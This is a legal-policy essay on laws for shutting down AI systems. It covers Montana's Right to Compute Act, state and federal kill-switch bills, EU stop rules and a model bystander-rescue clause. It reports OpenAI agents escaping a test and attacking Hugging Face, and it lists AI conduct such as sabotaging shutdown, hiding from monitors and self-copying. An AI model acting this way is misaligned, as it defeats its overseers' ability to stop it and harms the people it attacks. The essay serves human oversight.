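The NIST framework recommends mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that do not perform as intended. A careful company may therefore install an off switch, but the law requires it only to consider this advice.

Even this duty does not cover every system. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) points out that the act never defines a consequential decision. The act also exempts technology that gives people information or generates content in ordinary language, if its terms of use forbid unlawful content. A company that runs its pumps with an agent built on a chatbot might claim that exemption. A court should probably reject the claim, since controlling pumps differs from answering questions, but the act's wording makes the claim arguable.

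### Who removed the duty

The amendment published by the Montana Legislature shows that Zolnikov requested the change himself, but it gives no reason. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) records that a Senate committee approved the amended bill 13 to 0 on 25 February, and that the full Senate passed it 50 to 0. The House vote was 61 to 38.

A few weeks before the amendment, Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were regulating AI out of "fear mongering" and making things "unfair to business". That view may help explain why he gave up the shutdown duty, though he was talking about other states. Without better evidence, any claim that a company or lobbyist persuaded him would be a guess.

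Some descriptions of the bill still mentioned the shutdown rule after legislators dropped it. The bill's title on LegiScan still refers to "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". On 18 March, three weeks after the committee vote, Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, published an article praising the bill's "reliable mechanism to revert to human control". That October, he attached the article to *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), his testimony for a similar Ohio bill. The testimony itself correctly described Montana's safeguard as risk management.

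### What the government has to prove

The act's main rule is that any government restriction on people's ability to privately own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines such an interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. Computational resources include hardware, software, sensors and networks, so the rule covers a delivery robot as well as a data centre.

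Lawyers call this test strict scrutiny. American courts normally reserve it for limits on fundamental rights such as free speech. MultiState says it puts the burden of proof on the government and is very difficult to satisfy. Courts apply a more lenient test to most economic regulation, and usually uphold a rule if it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim.

The introduced bill accepted only compelling interests "in public health or safety". The enacted law drops those words, which helps the government a little. If an AI agent were emptying bank accounts, officials would not have to show that stopping it served public health or safety.

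The act lists four examples of compelling interests: risk management policies for infrastructure, dealing with deception and fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and preventing or ending nuisances created by "physical datacenter infrastructure". The last example fits a complaint about noisy cooling fans, but it would not fit a nuisance claim like California's against OpenAI, which concerns what software did. California's deception claim would fit the example on deception and fraud. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could accept other interests.

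### An emergency order to stop one system

Montana's Right to Compute Act gives state officials no power to shut down an AI system. If an AI system at a private power plant in the state started cutting off electricity to towns, an official who ordered the company to switch it off would need authority from another statute.

The company would then argue that the order fails the act's test. The official could give two reasons why the test does not apply. First, the act protects only lawful purposes. This argument is good if the company meant to cause the blackout, but weaker if it was simply trying to generate electricity. Second, the act defines "government actions" as laws, rules, permits, administrative practices and similar measures that a government entity has "enacted", and an order to one company on one night does not clearly fit that definition.

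If a court applied the test anyway, the order should survive. Keeping homes heated in winter is a compelling interest. The order is narrow if it covers only the faulty control system and ends once the company repairs it. The official should also be able to show that milder steps failed, for instance that the company refused to act when asked or could not regain control.

An order based on a prediction would be much easier to challenge. If tests suggest that a model might escape its operator's control next year, officials would struggle to show that stopping it now is "demonstrably necessary". The company could propose closer monitoring as a less restrictive alternative. Wynd Kaufmyn's necessity defence had a similar weakness, but officials, unlike her, could demand the company's test results if another law allowed it.

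### A general law requiring off switches

A general off-switch rule raises different problems, which depend largely on who makes it. If a Montana city required an off switch on every AI system, a court would probably strike the rule down as too broad, because it would cover even chess programs. A rule limited to delivery robots on pavements would have a better chance of surviving. The city could cite blocked wheelchair ramps as a reason for the rule and argue that an off switch hardly restricts anyone's use of a robot unless someone presses it. The operator would reply that a telephone line to its staff would be less restrictive.

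A city shutdown rule for power stations has the strongest safety case, but the Act's legislative history could count against it. Legislators deleted shutdown from the list of compelling interests and replaced it with a risk management policy. A company could argue that they had already chosen the less restrictive means. The city could answer that the list is open-ended and that a written policy does not by itself stop a system. The city's answer is better on the facts, but a judge might give weight to the deletion.

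The state legislature is in a stronger position than any city. The act is an ordinary statute, and one legislature generally cannot bind the next, so Montana's legislators could restore the shutdown duty by a simple majority when they meet in early 2027. If the two laws conflicted, a court would normally apply the newer and more specific one. An opponent would then have to rely on the state constitution. The act declares that Montana's constitutional rights to property and free expression "embody" a right to use computers, but judges decide what the constitution means and need not accept that declaration.

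The act therefore restrains cities, counties and state agencies more than the legislature that passed it. It does not restrain federal authorities, because it expressly leaves federal law unchanged.

### Bills in other states

ALEC, whose draft infrastructure law would raise penalties for intruders at data centres, also circulates a model *Right to Compute Act* based on Montana's enacted text. Legislators who copy the model will therefore start with a bill that lists a risk management policy, not a shutdown, as a compelling interest.

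| Bill | Progress | Duty on companies using AI in infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | Law since April 2025 | Risk management policy |
| Arizona HB 2342 | Signed in April 2025 | None |
| New Hampshire CACR 6 | Defeated in the House | None |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | Passed the House, then sent for further study by the Senate | None |
| Ohio HB 392 | Approved by a House committee | Risk management policy |
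| South Carolina H. 4657 | Introduced in January 2026 and sent to a House committee | Risk management policy |
| Virginia HB 1521 | Postponed in committee, now listed as dead | Risk management policy |

Only Montana has enacted the broad version. According to MultiState, Arizona's law just stops local governments from restricting the use of computing power in people's homes. None of the later bills seems to have revived the shutdown duty.

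New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. Its House passed HB 1124 on 11 March 2026, and its Senate referred the bill for "interim study" on 14 May (New Hampshire General Court, *HB1124*, 2026). The bill applies Montana's test to government but does not require companies to write even a risk management policy (New Hampshire General Court, *House Bill 1124*, 2026). An earlier proposal, CACR 6, would have amended the state constitution. It would have been a more serious obstacle to an off-switch law than anything Montana passed, because it would have bound future legislators too.

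Ohio's bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, is milder in some ways. The committee's version binds local governments and state agencies but expressly exempts the General Assembly, so state legislators could pass an off-switch law without meeting the test. It also lists the "continued and reliable operation" of critical infrastructure as a compelling interest, which would help an agency defend a shutdown requirement for power stations. Barkley had asked the committee to adopt Montana's tighter definition because he feared regulators could use a loose one to justify broad restrictions.

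The bill as introduced, also published by the Ohio General Assembly, would have let government prevent and remedy nuisances from "physical data center infrastructure". The committee's version drops "physical", so it might cover a rogue AI agent as well as a noisy building. It also drops "preventing", so officials might have to wait until harm has begun. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* dates the committee's report to 10 June 2026, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* does not show a vote by the full House.

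### Property, expression and investment

Supporters see computers as a modern form of property and a means of expression. Keith Ammon, who sponsored the New Hampshire measures, compared the right to compute with freedom of the press. He also worried that heavy regulation would leave "three giant companies controlling the whole space". Barkley argued in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) that a clear legal presumption in favour of computing would attract investment, because builders would know that a state could not ban a new chip or model merely for being powerful. He gave no figures showing that this had happened in Montana, where the law was then less than eight months old.

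Supporters of a right to compute mainly propose punishing harmful conduct and leaving the tools alone. Steve Cobb, who campaigned for the idea in New Hampshire, told Pluribus News that "we already have laws against doing bad things". This argument is persuasive when a person uses AI to commit fraud. It is much less persuasive when an AI agent causes harm that nobody intended, as happened at Hugging Face, because hacking law depends largely on human intent. An off-switch requirement is useful in such a case because it doesn't require proving anyone guilty.

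The free expression argument also has limits, because government can regulate what code does even though code is speech, as the DVD decryption case showed. Requiring a power station to be able to disconnect an AI model from its turbines would raise few free speech questions, whereas a ban on publishing the model would raise serious ones.

Critics object that the laws protect companies from the public's representatives. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the idea "deeply out of touch", citing polls that show wide support for AI rules. LSSC, which opposes state interference with local self-government, warns in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) that most of these bills would impose a very high legal standard on local action. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*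 reports the related criticism that large corporations would benefit most. A company with a thousand-acre data centre gets the same protection as a hobbyist with a home server, but is far more likely to face a regulation worth suing over.

The two sides are closer on off switches than this suggests. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault accept that states can require "human override mechanisms" for critical infrastructure without undermining the right. Zolnikov's first draft included such a requirement. Montana could therefore restore it and keep the rest of the act, and some of the act's strongest supporters would have little reason to object.

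### When a private person pulls the plug

In Hohfeld's terms, the act gives owners a limited immunity, because it restricts the government's power to change what they may do with their computers. It puts no duty on private individuals. The owner of a data centre can cite the act if a county official orders it to shut down, but must rely on the ordinary law of trespass and property damage or on the state's infrastructure offences if a protester climbs the fence and cuts the cables.

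The act gives the protester no defence either. It also does not help the owner of a household robot who wants to break a digital lock to stop the robot roaming, because the act does not change federal law or intellectual property rights.

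## How a right to disable could be written

No legislature seems to have given the public a general right to disable AI systems, and hardly anyone has proposed one. The bills that come closest require developers to build an off switch but let the developer or a government department decide when to use it. A drafter who wanted to go further would have to borrow from laws on other dangers, such as hot cars, train emergencies and unsafe factories. Based on those laws, the right could take four forms: a privilege for bystanders, a power for named officials, a duty on operators to provide an off switch and answer calls about it, and a protected channel for demanding a shutdown.

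### Who holds the switch in existing bills

In 2017 a non-binding European Parliament resolution recommended that robot designers build in "kill switches". California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, reports that by July 2026 many technology companies had agreed to let US agencies preview their models, but that no rule required them to keep a way to switch those models off.

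Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create that duty two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or only certain accounts, and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in an emergency. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends.

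Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the company. According to The Express Tribune, Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended rule could affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy had described a rule for "advanced" models, so whether the objection applies depends on how the bill defines that term. The objection is a good reason to base any wider right on the danger a system poses at the time, since prescription software rarely needs an emergency stop but a lifting robot may.

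Neither bill would protect a member of the public who stopped a machine.

### A privilege for bystanders

More than a dozen American states protect ordinary people who break into a parked car to rescue an animal, and several of them also protect people who rescue children. Tennessee passed its law for children in 2014 and added animals a year later. The car's owner cannot sue a rescuer who meets these conditions:

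- The car is locked, or the child or animal has no other reasonable way out.
- The rescuer honestly and reasonably believes that the child or animal is in imminent danger and that breaking in is necessary.
- She calls the police, the fire department or 911 before she breaks in.
- She uses no more force than necessary.
- She leaves a note on the windscreen with her contact details and the reason for breaking in.
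- She waits nearby with the child or animal until help arrives.

Other states have different terms. California also protects the rescuer from criminal charges. Florida lets the rescuer call the authorities immediately after breaking in. That would be the better rule for robots, because someone whose arm is caught in a machine may not have time to wait for a call. Indiana normally requires a person who breaks in to rescue an animal to pay half the cost of repairing the car.

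The note on the windscreen would be more useful on a robot than on a car. A remote operator may restart a delivery robot that has stopped for no obvious reason, but is less likely to do so after learning that it had trapped somebody's foot.

These statutes are easier to follow in a hurry than the general necessity defence. A rescuer can know the conditions beforehand, whereas someone who relies on necessity has to hope that a jury later agrees that her act was proportionate and that she had no reasonable alternative. But the conditions are workable partly because the danger is familiar. Most people know what heat does to a dog in a closed car, and they can see the dog. Few could tell whether a program that controls a chemical plant is malfunctioning or doing something unusual for a good reason. A privilege for bystanders should therefore cover dangers that an untrained person can recognise,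 which in practice means physical injury.

The privilege should also end when the danger ends. Froomkin and Colangelo ask whether a landowner may keep a trespassing driverless car as security for the damage it has done. The rescue statutes don't support this, because they protect people for getting a victim out, not for settling a claim against the owner.

### A power for named officials

British safety inspectors can already stop a dangerous workplace machine, such as a warehouse robot. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can issue a prohibition notice, even if nobody has been hurt. The notice can take effect at once. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the notice stays in force in the meantime unless the tribunal decides otherwise. Ignoring it can lead to two years in prison.

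Lieu and Moran's bill would create a similar power over AI models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
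- concealment by the model of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Officials could therefore act before anyone died, because a model hiding its activity from a monitor would already count as a covered incident.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, keep the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and its activity records, and warn users as far as practicable. It then has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking does not suspend the order. The request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company may also go to a federal appeal court within 60 days. Defying the order can cost $20 million a day. Like the British amendment on data centres, the bill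 sets no expiry date for an order.

Parts of the definitions would defeat the bill's purpose. Broadband Breakfast points out that covered incidents exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left. But the bill doesn't apply that condition to "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence. Congress could fix this by excluding tests only while they stay inside their controlled environment.

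The bill also applies only to a company that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this exempts a new model until the year after its release, because it had no earlier revenue. The Secretary could correct this by regulation, since the bill allows annual changes to the definitions of covered companies and technology, though not to the definition of a covered incident.

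A legal power also achieves little if its holder cannot put it into effect. DW notes that even a successful kill switch law would depend on the cooperation of private companies. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield gave a corporate example in a talk, *Building an Off Switch for AI*. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. Hadfield cited the columnist Ezra Klein's conclusion that anyone who had regarded the board as an off switch had reason to doubt that it worked. The board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave with him.

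The case for a specific power is still strong, because officials without one may improvise with other laws. Lieu complained that the Department of Commerce had "awkwardly" used an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public temporarily. The bill would at least make officials choose a proportionate measure and warn people who depend on the model.

### A duty to provide an off switch and answer it

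The Regulation of Railways Act 1868 required British railway companies to give passengers a way to contact staff, and so call for a stop, on trains that ran more than 20 miles without stopping. A passenger who used it "without reasonable and sufficient cause" could be fined up to £5. The current railway byelaws keep this arrangement, with a maximum fine of £1,000.

If anyone can use an emergency stop, some people may press it as a prank. In the United States, false fire alarms are deterred by punishment. In California, a person who deliberately and maliciously raises one can spend a year in jail, and longer if somebody dies or is badly hurt as a result. Escalator stop buttons deter pranksters more through embarrassment, because the American safety code requires a cover that sounds an alarm when someone lifts it. Both methods leave the control within reach of a person who has a good reason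 to use it. A robot with cameras would also often record who pressed its button.

An honest passenger can also stop a train in the wrong place. In 1972 a fire broke out on a Japanese train in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 kilometres long. The crew followed the rules and stopped inside the tunnel, and 30 people died. Japan's railway then changed its rules so that a burning train would keep going until it left the tunnel. European technical standards now apply the same lesson to the passenger alarm. Pulling the handle while the train is leaving a platform applies the brakes directly. At other times it alerts the driver, who can continue to a safer stopping place. If the driver doesn't respond within about ten seconds, the brakes come on automatically.

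That design would suit many AI systems. A member of the public could press a button on a driverless bus, for example, and the remote operator would have ten seconds to choose a better place to stop. The design would work much less well for a robot that is crushing someone, because ten seconds is far too long.

#### The European stop requirements

EU law comes closest to a general duty to fit off switches. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a high-risk AI system to let its overseer interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because a sudden halt may be dangerous, as it was in the tunnel. But the company using the system assigns the overseer, and Article 14 doesn't give bystanders a stop button or the right to use one.

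It does not apply yet either. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as managing electricity and water supplies, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of 8 July 2026 postponed the rules to these dates, partly because the technical standards were late.

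The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is more useful to a bystander. It applies from 20 January 2027, and its rule on emergency stops largely repeats one in the directive it replaces. Most machinery must have at least one emergency stop that people can identify, see and reach quickly. The control must stop the danger as fast as possible without creating another, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Manufacturers may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk. If a machine moves by itself under remote supervision, the supervisor must also be able to stop it from a distance. The Regulation does not cover aircraft or ordinary road vehicles, so it does not require an emergency stop on a drone or a robotaxi.

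An emergency stop on the outside of a robot works for anyone who can reach it. In Hohfeld's terms, the manufacturer has a duty to fit the button, but the Regulation does not give a passer-by the liberty to press it. That liberty has to come from the operator's implied consent or from a defence in national law, such as necessity.

The July 2026 amendments also changed which law covers AI in machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will go into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying under the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instructs the Commission to add them to the annex that already contains the emergency stop rule. When it does so, the Commission could also require that a robot's AI be unable to override its stop button.

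#### When there is nothing to press

Bystanders have no button to stop software that runs on somebody else's computers, and the software's customers have much the same problem. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* describes businesses that want to be able to stop an outside AI system if it goes wrong, but cannot unplug it because it is not on their premises. Some large companies do not know when a supplier has switched on an AI function in a product they use.

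For such systems, the law has to require operators to respond when contacted. California already makes robotaxi companies answer officials within 30 seconds. A broader law could require the operator of any AI agent to publish an emergency contact, staff it at all hours, and give the person who answers the authority to pause the agent. Lieu and Moran's bill suggests some milder responses, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital whose prescription software malfunctions could then use last month's version instead of losing the software altogether, which would address much of Paul's concern about doctors.

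The safest arrangement gives the public direct control only over the machine in front of them and sends any request for a wider stop to a trained person who can question the caller. A vandal who presses the button on a robot stops only that robot, but an attacker could halt every robot in a city through a web page that accepts stop commands from the public.

### A protected channel for demanding a shutdown

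Many people who notice that an AI system is dangerous will be unable to stop it, or too unsure to try. They need someone to report it to and protection from the consequences of reporting it.

California already has part of this. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The act also forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks, if their work involves managing such incidents. This would not obviously help a contractor or a cleaner. More importantly, a report does not start any process for stopping the model.

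British employment law protects some workers who do more than report a danger. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer may not penalise a worker for taking appropriate steps to protect people from a danger the worker reasonably believes is serious and imminent. A technician who paused a warehouse robot as it rolled towards a colleague would have a good claim if the company sacked him for it. But an employer may still fairly dismiss someone who acted very carelessly, and the Act gives no defence to a criminal charge.

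Copyright law may be the best existing model for outsiders. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner who finds an infringing film online can send the hosting company a notice. The host promptly removes the film to keep its protection from liability, then tells the customer who posted it. If the customer sends a counter-notice, the host must normally restore the film within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice can be liable for damages.

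A similar notice could tell a cloud company that a customer's agent is attacking other people. The host would suspend the agent, save its records and inform the customer. A host that acted in good faith would not be liable to the customer, but one that ignored a credible notice could share liability for any damage the agent did afterwards. The copyright timetable would need to be shortened, because ten business days is a long time for a legitimate company to be without its software. A person at the host should review a disputed suspension within hours.

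Copyright notices also show how people would abuse shutdown notices. A business can send a false copyright notice to remove a competitor's material, and the penalty deters few people because the victim usually has to prove that the sender knew the claim was false. A false shutdown notice could do much more harm, for example by suspending the software that schedules a rival's deliveries. The law should require senders to identify themselves and attach evidence of the attack, such as server logs. It should punish carelessness as well as lying, at least when the sender is a company.

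### A model clause

A single statute could contain all four forms, but most of it would be administrative detail about officials, hosts and telephone lines. The privilege for bystanders is the part that people would have to remember in an emergency, so it should be short. One version might read:

> (1) A person may stop an automated system, or move it away from someone, without its operator's permission if they honestly and reasonably believe that it is killing or seriously injuring someone or is about to, and that nobody with authority over it will stop it in time.
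>
> (2) They must use the least damaging means that they reasonably believe will work.
>
> (3) They must tell the operator or the emergency services what they are doing and why, before they act if there is time, and otherwise as soon as it is safe.
>
> (4) A person who complies with subsections (1) to (3) commits no offence and owes the operator nothing, even if the belief was mistaken.
>
> (5) If stopping the system harms someone else, the operator must compensate them if the system was dangerous, and the state must compensate them if it was not.
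>
> (6) This section does not permit anyone to enter a computer without authority, jam radio signals, or cut off power or communications to anything except the dangerous system. It does not limit any other defence.
>
> (7) A person who stops an automated system under the pretence of an emergency, knowing that there is none, commits an offence.

"Automated system" would mean any machine or software that acts without a person directing each step. A definition limited to AI would lead to arguments about what was inside the machine, which a bystander cannot know.

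Subsection (1) sets a high threshold. It does not protect someone who acts out of dislike for robotaxis or fear of what AI may do in three years. The law on defence of property already covers cases such as a robot about to drive into a shop window, and subsection (6) leaves that law in place, so the case for lowering the threshold to include property damage is weaker. The statute is most useful for giving people confidence to act when somebody is being hurt.

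The choice in subsection (4) to excuse reasonable mistakes is more open to dispute, because it makes an innocent operator bear the cost. Splitting the repair bill, as Indiana does for car windows, is a possible compromise, but it would be harsh here because half the price of an industrial robot could bankrupt a family. It would also leave a rescuer worse off than under existing law, which usually excuses a reasonable mistake made in defence of another person. Operators can insure against the loss, and can reduce it by making machines whose normal behaviour does not look like an attack.

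Subsection (5) protects people who depend on the machine. Stopping a delivery robot might delay a patient's medicine, and the patient should not have to bear that loss because a stranger acted reasonably. Making the state pay when there was no danger would cost public money, but it is fairer than charging the stranger or leaving the patient with nothing. The operator could still dispute whether it or the state owed the compensation.

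The clause does not settle who has to prove that the bystander's belief was reasonable. In American self-defence cases, prosecutors generally have to disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt once there is some evidence for it. For necessity, however, California puts the burden of proof on the defendant. The self-defence rule would be sensible here, because a bystander who has just pulled a child from under a robot should not need to collect evidence for a trial.

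In the United States, the clause would have full effect only if Congress passed it. A state could use it to block charges and lawsuits under its own law, but not charges under the federal aircraft sabotage statute. The British Parliament could enact the whole clause.

### Testing the clause on four machines

| Situation | Does the clause protect a stranger who stops it? | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
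| A robot is injuring someone | Yes | A reachable stop button that also releases the victim |
| A camera drone hovers over a garden | No | Action against the drone's operator |
| A software agent is attacking a company | No, if it runs on someone else's computers | A notice to the host and an operator who answers |
| A data centre is running a dangerous model | Rarely | An official's order, or staff with authority to pause it |

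**The robot** case fits the clause best. The care home visitor who finds a lifting robot crushing a resident plainly meets the threshold. He may press the stop button, unplug the robot or, if neither works, break it. He must then tell the staff, and he would be wise to leave it unplugged until they arrive.

Pulling the plug may not free the resident, because many robot arms have brakes that lock when the power fails. The clause allows the visitor to force the arm away, but he may not be strong enough. Only the manufacturer can solve that, by fitting a release that an untrained person can work, so the privilege has to be accompanied by a duty on operators and manufacturers.

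A person might also disable a machine because they wrongly believe it is hurting someone. For example, a man might think a physiotherapy robot is breaking his mother's leg when it bends her knee and she cries out in pain. If he presses the stop button, he owes nothing and the session resumes ten minutes later. He loses the protection if he smashes the robot with a fire extinguisher when the stop button is in plain view, because he has not used the least damaging means.

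The clause does not protect a woman who disables **the hovering drone** filming her in her garden, because filming does not injure her in the sense that subsection (1) requires. Froomkin and Colangelo would probably give her more scope to act, but jamming the drone or making it fall could hurt bystanders. If the drone instead dives at her child, the clause protects her if she knocks it away, which the aircraft sabotage statute does not expressly do.

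A public stop button would not help with drones either. It would have to be a radio command to land that anyone on the ground could send. Thieves would use it to steal drones, and an attacker could bring down one carrying blood to a hospital or searching for a missing person.

**The software agent** shows the clause's main limitation. An agent that steals files has not injured anyone, so subsection (1) does not apply. If the agent attacked a hospital and endangered patients, subsection (6) would still forbid the hospital's technicians to enter the operator's computers. That restriction is deliberate, because the technicians could harm an innocent company by mistake. They need no new privilege to block the agent on their own network.

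The other forms of the right would be more useful. In July 2026 Hugging Face could have sent a notice to the cloud company Modal, which would have had to suspend the application the agents were using. If the law also required companies to label their agents' traffic with an emergency contact, Hugging Face might have called OpenAI within hours. An escaped agent might remove the label, and a criminal would not attach one. The rule would mainly help with accidents by companies that want to obey the law, which fairly describes the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

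**The data centre** is the hardest case because the possible harm on each side is so large. Subsection (1) does not protect the contractor who presses the emergency power button to stop a model from escaping, unless he reasonably believes the model is about to kill or seriously injure someone. If other customers' machines share the room, subsection (6) also excludes him, because the button would cut off their power. He could still argue necessity.

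The law could lower the threshold for him. Lieu and Moran define loss-of-control scenarios to include a model gaining access to its own weights without authorisation, or subverting a monitoring or shutdown system. Staff could see such events in the records long before anyone was hurt. But most people who walk through a data centre could not interpret those records, and a general right to act on them would give every intruder a plausible excuse.

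A better rule would apply the lower threshold only to trained people. The law could require each large developer to name someone on every shift who may pause a model on seeing one of those signs, without asking a manager. It could also forbid the company to punish that person for an honest mistake. The pause should affect only that model. If the model is in training, the company can usually resume from a saved copy and loses little except time. If hospitals are using it, the company should have an earlier version ready to take over.

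The contractor would then only need to reach the person on duty. If nobody answered, he could call the Secretary, who could order a shutdown under Lieu and Moran's bill but would first have to consult two other parts of the government. The bill should let the Secretary order a short pause, perhaps 24 hours, before consulting them, because a model can copy itself in much less time than three departments need to agree.

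Even a good rule for staff depends on their judgement. The OpenAI employees who advised in June that there was no need to stop the hacking tests had a legal right to disable the agents.
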